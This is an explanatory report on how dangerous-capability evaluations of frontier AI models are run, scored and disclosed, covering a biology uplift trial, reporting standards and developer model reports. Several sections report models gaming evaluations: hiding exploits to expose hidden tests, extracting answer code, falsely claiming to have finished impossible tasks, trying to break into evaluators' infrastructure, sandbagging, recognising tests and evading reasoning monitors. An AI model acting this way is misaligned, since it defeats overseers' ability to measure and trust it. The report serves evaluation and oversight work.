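Measuring uplift requires two groups that differ only in their access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries.

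Participants came from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and received hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the protocol. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, so that prior training would not differ between the groups. They then worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

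The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

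The trial was inconclusive because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it was likely to find no significant difference even if AI helped substantially.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Other results also point towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the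 other group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

The models' age also limits what the trial shows about current risk. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Later models may give better advice, and people may become better at asking for it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

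Participants also used the models lightly. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, whereas AISI's cyber tests allowed an agent 50 million tokens for a single attempt. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. However, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more tokens may not have helped without better questions or a better harness.

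The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into a complete project. The results therefore apply to individual laboratory skills, and a person who succeeded in the trial might still have failed at the whole process.

### Risk beyond existing tools

The biology trial measured the effect of having AI compared with having none, which is different from the marginal risk of a new model. A novice in June 2025 could already use o3, so the relevant baseline for GPT-5's release would have included o3. To measure both effects, an evaluator could divide novices into three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and existing models, and one with all of these plus the new model.

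Suppose the success rates in these groups are 10%, 25% and 28%. AI as a whole adds 18 points, but the new model adds only three. At the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the 18-point difference takes about 70 people per group, while detecting the three-point difference takes about 3,400. The entire biology trial had 153 people. A human trial can therefore easily miss a small marginal risk, even one that matters because the potential harm is severe.

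Comparing the new model's benchmark score with an earlier model's is much cheaper than measuring a human baseline. When a developer has no human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and to provide another reference point, such as the scores of previously released models. These scores can show that a new model has more knowledge, but testing whether that knowledge makes an attack more likely to succeed requires human participants.

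The evaluator also has to decide which existing tools to include in the baseline. An open-weight model will remain available whatever the developer does, but the developer could withdraw its own previous model. Including that previous model could make a series of releases look harmless. If five releases each raise novices' success rate by three percentage points, comparing each with the one before would never show the total increase of 15 points. Using a fixed no-AI baseline alongside the updated one would show it.

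## Scoring rules, excluded runs and the version tested

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and budget and still publish different scores. They may count successes differently, exclude different runs, or test different versions of the model.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the counting rule matters. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long cyber challenges (64%), but its average success rate was 26% because it often failed at challenges it could sometimes solve. GPT-5.4 solved five, with an average success rate of 9%. GPT-5.5 therefore did 1.4 times as well as GPT-5.4 by challenges solved, but nearly three times as well by average success rate.

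The scoring rule can also change a ranking. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest score when one success in five attempts was enough, but the second highest on single attempts. OpenAI scores its own cyber ranges more leniently, since a model passes a scenario if any of 16 trials succeeds.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

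The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not published |

METR normally runs each task six times, so a few cheating runs can change a task's success rate a lot. A model that passes once honestly, fails once honestly and passes four times by cheating has a success rate of 17% if cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 83% if they count as passes.

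Counting cheating as failure can understate a dangerous capability. The rule assumes that the model could not have done the task properly in that run, but a model can take shortcuts on tasks it is able to do.

Counting cheating as success assumes that getting around a task takes the same ability as doing it. Extracting an answer from hidden code may take skill, but it doesn't show that the model could do days of software engineering.

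Discarding runs in which a model cheated assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises its score. The exclusions also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper bound of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower bound.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on reviewers detecting the cheating, and METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Two of the estimates are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the third.

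METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion rests partly on the developer's own evidence.

The scoring rule also determines how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

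OpenAI reports an earlier, smaller revision, in which METR's estimated time horizon for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours on the first pass to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. If horizons double every four months, the correction removed more than four months of apparent progress.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can raise the 16-hour limit, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score cheating.

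### Finding the runs that cheated

METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. AISI also uses a language model to search for cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

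Asking the model about cheating is a poor substitute for reviewing the transcripts. The models AISI questioned described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but that assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating.

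Evaluators can also look for cheating in the scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in a held-out part. An agent that relies on the shortcut scores much higher on the public part. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasoning, but it can miss a shortcut that works equally well on both parts.

A cheating rate from one test may not apply to another. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, finds that the measured rate depends on the task's framing, the tools the model may use, the grader's behavior and the choice of harness. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, while UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1% on tests by the company Gray Swan. A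 report therefore needs to give the number of cheating runs in its own evaluation and explain how the evaluator scored them.

### Contamination, broken tasks and refusals

A model with internet access can find answers during the test even if they were not in its training data. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) relied on searching for published solutions or overwriting tests. This share is small, but it could matter a great deal if those runs were on the hardest tasks, which may decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

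OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. ISED suggests keeping some test items unpublished and comparing the model's score on them with its score on the public ones. A much higher score on the public items would suggest contamination if the two sets are equally difficult.

A broken task can lower a score if a missing file makes it impossible, or raise the score if a leaked answer makes it trivial. It can also lead a model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

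An evaluator who finds a broken task should exclude it for every model and report the exclusion. Checking only the tasks that one model failed would favour that model, because the evaluator would remove its unfair failures without looking for its unearned successes. The scorer also needs to check the work itself, because accepting a model's false claim to have finished would record a failure as a success. On a deliberately impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

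OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. Excluding refused tasks has the same weakness as discarding cheating runs, since the tasks that remain may be easier or less dangerous. Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probed the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused. This is a sensible way to explore what the model can do, but the findings don't describe either version alone.

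### Sandbagging and recognising a test

A model that deliberately underperforms can look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to do badly. In the test scenario, high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's capabilities or block its deployment.

GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, where the incentive was to score below 50%. GPT-5, by contrast, sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities, as Apollo reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*.

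Apollo also examined GPT-5.5's written reasoning. On the third set, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, and some identified it as a test for sandbagging or deception. The figure was 0% in the counterfactual samples, which had no such incentive. This suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty. If so, it might still underperform when it doesn't recognise one.

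Awareness that the model put into words can't account for all of its good performance. Only 0.4% of its answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model got about 99% of those samples right.

Awareness of the test that the model didn't put into words could still affect the results. Forkast quotes a similar warning from Apollo about GPT-5.6 Sol, that less verbalised awareness might mean either that a model is less aware of the test or that its awareness is "less visible to evaluators." Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as a check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

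### Testing before and after safeguards

Testing a model with its safeguards on helps show what users can get from the released product, while testing it without them helps show what someone could get by breaking the safeguards, retraining the model or stealing its weights. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both results, and they found that companies rarely did.

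The researchers, at FAR.AI, illustrated the argument with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

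| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if judged only on chemistry knowledge, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if judged only on refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, combines the two results using illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those limits, o1 might be safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers as long as nobody could steal or retrain it, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards. The other two models might be safe with broader access.

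If the knowledge limit were 80%, all four models might be suitable for release. GPT-4o's willingness to answer would still be a warning about a more capable successor, and a developer that tested only knowledge would miss it.

The researchers call their limits arbitrary, and 39 requests are too few for precise estimates. If each response counts as either compliance or refusal, a rate of 10–15% means four to six responses. The 95% confidence intervals for those rates have upper ends between 24% and 30%, so the three better models' true rates could be at or above the 20% limit. GPT-4o's interval, about 35% to 65%, is entirely above it.

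One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if a model lacks dangerous knowledge, it may not matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests also help developers prepare for later models that have that knowledge. They accept that making a version without refusals can create a security risk, and recommend strict limits on who can use it.

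### Naming the version

Developers often give evaluators a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, before they have finished the release version. In *Scheming research*, Apollo lists tests of a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4, a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Further training could have changed that before release, so the finding may not apply to the finished model.

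Safeguard settings can matter just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of AISI's attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested it without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's capabilities, but not of what an ordinary user could get it to do. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, but its public summary doesn't specify which produced the time-horizon estimates.

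OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card makes a more obvious mistake by naming the wrong model in one of its conclusions. Its section on AI self-improvement concludes that GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, falls below the High capability threshold, although the results that follow include GPT-5.5. The wording is probably left over from the previous card.

ISED asks evaluators to give the model's version, prompts and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its answers are. OpenAI's list adds the reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. A report that covers several versions should give these details for each result.

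### What a confidence interval covers

If a model solves 83 of 100 tasks, ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. This is a plausible range for the model's success rate over a large supply of similar tasks. ISED describes it as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, but that range should be wider because the score on a new set also varies by chance. On another 100 tasks, the model's score could differ from the first by ten points.

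The interval is calculated as if all 83 successes were genuine. If ten of them came from cheating, it would be about 64% to 81% with those runs counted as failures, or 72% to 88% with them discarded. The interval also doesn't account for contaminated or broken tasks, deliberate underperformance, or differences between the tested model and the released one. Testing on ten times as many tasks would narrow the interval to about 81% to 85% but wouldn't correct these errors.

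METR's published intervals also leave out the uncertainty in human task times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including it widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's measured rate of progress is less sensitive to these errors than its time horizon for any one model.

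## What the reporting standards ask for

Since 2025, researchers, government bodies and OpenAI have published at least six lists of what an evaluator should disclose. None is binding by itself. All six include what the evaluator tested and how, but they differ on how much the evaluator should say about the inference budget, the tuning record, baselines and conflicts of interest.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

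The most detailed list is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for developers who write model reports and outsiders who assess them. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, made for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts and revised the result with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. To check that different readers would give similar grades, they had five people apply a near-final version to two recent model reports, and then clarified the wording.

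The standard by McCaslin and colleagues is at version 1, which seems to be the only version so far. GovAI, a research organisation where two of the authors work, lists no later version on its page for the paper. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It does not fully cover human uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests.

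Of STREAM's 28 criteria, three cover the threat the test is meant to help assess, nine the construction and grading of the test, three elicitation, three the model's results, five baselines and five interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a multiple-choice test with no human baseline has to meet only 19. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it gives all the information STREAM lists as the minimum, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the information listed for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report that misses full credit on any criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

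To meet the minimum for elicitation, the developer must state which version of the model it tested, whether that version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. It must also briefly describe the prompts, tools, harness and how it sampled answers. Full credit requires more detail, including how the developer designed the prompts, what data it used for any fine-tuning and how hard it tried to get around the safeguards. If it tested only an earlier version, it should estimate how that version's capabilities differ from the released model's. It should also state the "resource ceilings", such as the maximum number of tokens.

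A developer can therefore meet the minimum without reporting the token limit, although the minimum for human baselines includes the time limit. It could report that experts had eight hours but not that the model had 200,000 tokens. It might still earn the full point, because full credit requires only "all or most" of the extra details. The omission matters more for long cyber tasks, where AISI found scores still rising at 50 million tokens, than for short biology questions.

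McCaslin and colleagues also ask for results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer did not test any. In their invented example, a model averages 52.6% over five runs with extra scaffolding and the standard resource limit. With the same scaffolding, an "extended" limit and the best of five samples, it scores 63.7%. Because two conditions changed at once, readers can't tell how much of the 11.1-point gain came from the larger limit and how much from taking the best of five.

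STREAM's requests about human baselines also come in two levels. The minimum includes the participants' scores and time limit. For full credit, the developer must also report how it motivated the participants, how long they typically spent on a question and how their test differed from the model's. The developer doesn't have to make the two tests match. If there is no human baseline, the developer can instead use a danger level set by a panel of experts as the reference point.

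The interpretation criteria require the developer to link its conclusions about risk to the evidence and say what results would have changed those conclusions. The developer should predict how much better elicitation could raise the model's performance over the next three to six months and, for an open-weight model, which anyone can keep modifying, over the next 12 to 24 months as well. It should also report how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

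A related criterion is whether the report states which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score means only that the developer should test further. Choosing these scores in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

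### Lists written for other evaluators

In *Audit Cards*, the academic researchers Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to the people carrying out the test. They draw on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts to propose a template that auditors can publish separately or add to a model report. The template covers who the auditors are, who chose and paid them, what access they had to the model, how much computing, time and funding they had, and what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further fine-tuning. The researchers refer auditors to more specialised guidance on how to report particular types of test.

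They also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from zero to two. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid, the two lowest averages in the template.

Two of the lists from government bodies concentrate on procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. CAISI, a centre within NIST, the US standards agency, released the draft on 30 January 2026. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The comment period closed on 31 March. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the draft, which suggests that no final version had appeared by then.

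According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers object that the draft presents the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement. Publishing each task's results from those runs would clarify the 5% result in the background section by showing whether the model always solves the same five tasks.

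Under the International Network's own guidance, third-party evaluators should document the reasoning effort, the number of trials and the company serving the model, as well as the discarded settings described earlier. The same model can perform differently on different companies' servers, for example because one company has compressed the model's parameters to save memory. Many of the requests are for records to keep, such as full logs and the exact version of the code, and the guidance doesn't always specify which of them to publish. It also leaves agentic tests, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results to other documents, and mentions inference scaling only briefly.

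ISED's principles appear in a blog post addressed to evaluators of every kind. Under the principles, evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model's specifications, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk. The principles are general enough to fit almost any test, but an evaluator could follow them without stating a token limit.

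OpenAI is the most specific about budgets. Its May 2026 playbook ends with a list of details that OpenAI thinks future standards for third-party evaluators should require, at least for frontier systems on agentic tasks. The list includes limits on turns, tokens, attempts and time, the cost and, where applicable, the expected cost per success. It omits confidence intervals and conflicts of interest. Evaluators can depend on OpenAI for access to a model's written reasoning, so readers have good reason to ask about their relationship with the company.

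### Where the lists differ

In the table, "general" means a broader request, such as one for the method or settings, could cover the item without naming it. A dash means no specific request. The NIST column is based on Princeton University's account of the draft.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | NIST draft | International Network | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference budget | For full credit | Compute, time and funding | Number of trials | Trials and reasoning effort | General | Yes |
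| Tuning record | Prompt design, for full credit | General | General | Yes | General | Elicitation methods |
| Harness | Yes | General | General | General | General | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | General | General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for its absence; unmatched | General | — | Optional; unmatched | — | — |
| AI baseline | Possible substitute for a human one; unmatched | General | General | Optional; unmatched | Comparison with other models; unmatched | Matched budget, for controlled comparisons |
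| Uncertainty | Yes | General | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Conflicts of interest | Affiliations of test writers and graders | Yes | — | — | Yes | — |

OpenAI has the clearest requirement for a matched baseline, but it applies only when an evaluator claims that one system outperforms another under shared conditions. STREAM has no equivalent, so a developer could meet that standard in full while comparing a new model given 50 million tokens with an older one given 2 million, as long as it disclosed both limits. Careful readers could see that the comparison was unfair, but they wouldn't know how the older model would have done with the larger budget.

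Tuning is another weak point. A developer might satisfy STREAM by describing how it designed its prompts, without disclosing that it tried 50 of them. The International Network's record of discarded settings would show this if the evaluator published it.

### A disclosure for the 5% result

The sentence "the model solved 5% of the cyber tasks" gives readers almost nothing in the table. Suppose the developer wants to use this result to argue that its model lacks dangerous cyber skills. This is a capability claim, so the developer has to show that it made a serious effort to bring those skills out. The following invented disclosure combines requirements from several of the lists:

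> This test measures whether Model X can break into software without human help. The developer tested the release version with its refusals reduced, at the highest reasoning setting, in an open-source harness with a terminal, compaction and no internet access. The developer spent 60 staff hours trying 12 configurations on 40 separate tasks, then ran only the best one on the 100 private tasks reported here. The model made ten attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and no limit on turns or time. Attempts used 38 million tokens on average and cost $7,600 in total, or $152 per success. The average success rate was 5% (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%). The model solved eight tasks at least once, and no attempt succeeded after passing 10 million tokens. Staff read the transcript of every apparent success and counted three as failures because they used leaked answers. The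 11 attempts in which the model refused also count as failures. The previous model scored 2% with the same budget and tuning effort. Five professional security testers, with eight hours per task and no AI, solved 12 of 20 randomly chosen tasks. Model X averaged 4% on those 20. Before the test, the developer decided that a score below 10% would be evidence that the model falls short of its capability threshold. The developer wrote the tasks and paid the security testers. Nobody outside the company reviewed the results.

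This is short enough for a model report and rules out several explanations that the single sentence left open. The token limit probably didn't hold the score down, because no attempt succeeded between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Refusals affected only 11 of 1,000 attempts, so they lowered the score by at most about one percentage point. The developer tuned on separate tasks, so picking the luckiest of 12 configurations didn't inflate the score.

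The number of tasks solved shows how much extra attempts would help an attacker. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 40 of the 100 in ten attempts at each. It solved eight, so its successes are concentrated on a few tasks, and an attacker would gain little by retrying most of the others.

Readers can also see what remains uncertain. Sixty hours of tuning may be much less than a well-funded attacker would spend, and another harness might work better. The human baseline isn't matched on cost: at $100 an hour, a security tester's eight hours cost $800, while an attempt that uses all 50 million tokens costs about $10 at the price implied by the disclosure. A larger token limit probably wouldn't close the performance gap with this harness, but spending the $790 difference on skilled labour to build a better harness might.

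The evidence readers need depends on the claim. If the developer claimed only that Model X is better than its predecessor, readers would need the uncertainty in both scores but not the human baseline. If the 5% were the share of attacks that got past a safeguard, readers would need to know the attackers' skill, working hours and tools.

### Checklists and box-ticking

A fixed checklist makes reports easier to compare. When every developer answers the same questions, readers can see which ones a developer skipped, and developers have less freedom to omit an answer because it looks bad. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make empty answers harder to give by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of vague ones, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed.

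Checklists can also encourage developers to do only what is on the list. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation, but gives no evidence that they have. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and similarly argue that relying on fixed metrics invites people to game them. Their review is only indirect evidence about checklists, because it covers tests and not reporting standards.

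The standards' own scoring rules raise more specific concerns. Under STREAM, a developer that never checked its automated grader against human graders can get full credit for that criterion by briefly explaining why. The same is true if it tested the model under only one set of conditions. Staufer and colleagues likewise give full marks for review to a report that admits nobody reviewed the work and justifies the omission. These rules make sense for grading openness, but a developer could advertise a high score as evidence of careful testing.

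Adding up the points can also hide an important omission. If STREAM applied to the cyber test in the example, 20 of its criteria would be relevant. A report that left out the token limit but met every other requirement would score at least 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5%, even though that omission could make the result impossible to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues insist on full credit for every criterion, which helps guard against this, but ranking reports by their average score would remove that protection.

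Disclosure lets readers find errors that a checklist would miss, such as an apparent one in the paper by Yu and colleagues. They estimate how often a model's users are exposed to harmful content by multiplying the share of harmful requests the model answers by how common such requests are. For violence and extremism, 19.4% times 0.79% is about 0.15%, but their table lists 1.15%. For sexual content, 15.2% times 5.93% is about 0.90%, but the table lists 0.12%. Each listed result is what the formula gives with the other category's prevalence, so the researchers probably swapped the two prevalence figures. The table would pass a checklist that required the inputs, the formula and the result, but readers can find the error only because the researchers published all three.

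The strongest argument for tailoring requirements to the claim is that some items help with one claim but are useless or harmful for another. A matched budget makes a comparison fairer but can understate a model's maximum capability. A human baseline helps readers judge a capability score but adds little to a safeguard test. STREAM already has separate criteria for human and automated grading, and a standard could also have separate criteria for different claims.

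Under the standards, every report would give the model version, harness, budget, number of attempts, scoring rule, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. For a capability claim, the report would also include the tuning record, scores at several budgets and the score that would have caused concern. For a comparison, it would also state how much each system was tuned and give results at a matched budget. For a safeguard claim, it would describe the attackers and their resources.

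The main risk is that a developer could wait to see the result, then choose the claim with the lightest reporting requirements. It might call a weakly elicited 5% score a comparison to avoid publishing scores at larger budgets, then cite the same score to argue that the model is below a capability threshold. Preregistration would make this harder. The International Network describes it as best practice for evaluators to approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. A standard could also base its requirements on how the developer uses a result, regardless of the label. A developer that relies on a score to say that a model is below a threshold would then have to meet the requirements for a capability claim.

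## What developers publish

Model reports vary widely in detail between developers, and even between tests in the same report. Several reviews from 2025 compare what developers disclosed. The models in these reviews are now old, but the gaps in disclosure they identified are useful for judging newer reports.

### Three reports scored against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti checked three model reports against STREAM's criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM, which came out after all three reports.

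For most tests, two of the researchers independently checked every applicable criterion and recorded their reasons. All three then discussed the grades, settled a few disagreements by majority vote and invited each company to comment. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the reports earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one test earned full credit. Individual tests usually earned credit on far fewer criteria. The o3 report earned at least partial credit on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. The best-reported test for Claude 4 earned credit on 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini on 5 of 19.

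Developers could have filled some gaps in their reports by copying one another. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, and only the other two gave human scores. Anthropic also published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

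OpenAI was less clear about the format of the virology test. Models had to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. After OpenAI published its report, SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so there was probably an improvement that didn't show in the easier format.

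No report earned even partial credit on the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in enough detail, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers can't tell whether the questions required isolated facts or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive details removed.

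The study covers only one type of test in one area of risk, and the researchers accept that other readers might grade some criteria differently. Their overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

### The missing baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better on every test but couldn't tell whether its scores were high enough to be worrying.

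Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published work. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly scored within the margin of error of them on the other three. A score well below expert level can help rule out a dangerous capability, so the added scores removed one possible argument that the model was safe.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, Google's tests put Gemini 2.5 Pro below the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That conclusion could be right even if the model answered questions as well as experts, since building a weapon also takes practical skill. But a reader who saw the experts' scores would know to look for that explanation.

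The added baseline favours Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. o3 scored 15 points lower and o1 24 points lower when they had to find every correct answer, although the questions also differed slightly. The expert scores came from three separate papers, so the experts' working conditions may also have differed from test to test. Google DeepMind could have avoided most of these problems by giving experts the same questions in the same format.

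### Broader surveys

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed whether six developers had tested their models both with and without safeguards. Only OpenAI, in its report on o1, had published a detailed comparison. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions but didn't specify how often they still refused or report results with safeguards on. Google reported only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could fine-tune two versions of it with no restrictions on the training data.

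Meta summarized its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that left out whether the safeguards were on. In a separate cyber study, it described some models as having no guardrails, but those models still refused some requests. The review found no detailed safety results from DeepSeek or Alibaba. It described each company's practice but didn't score it on a common scale.

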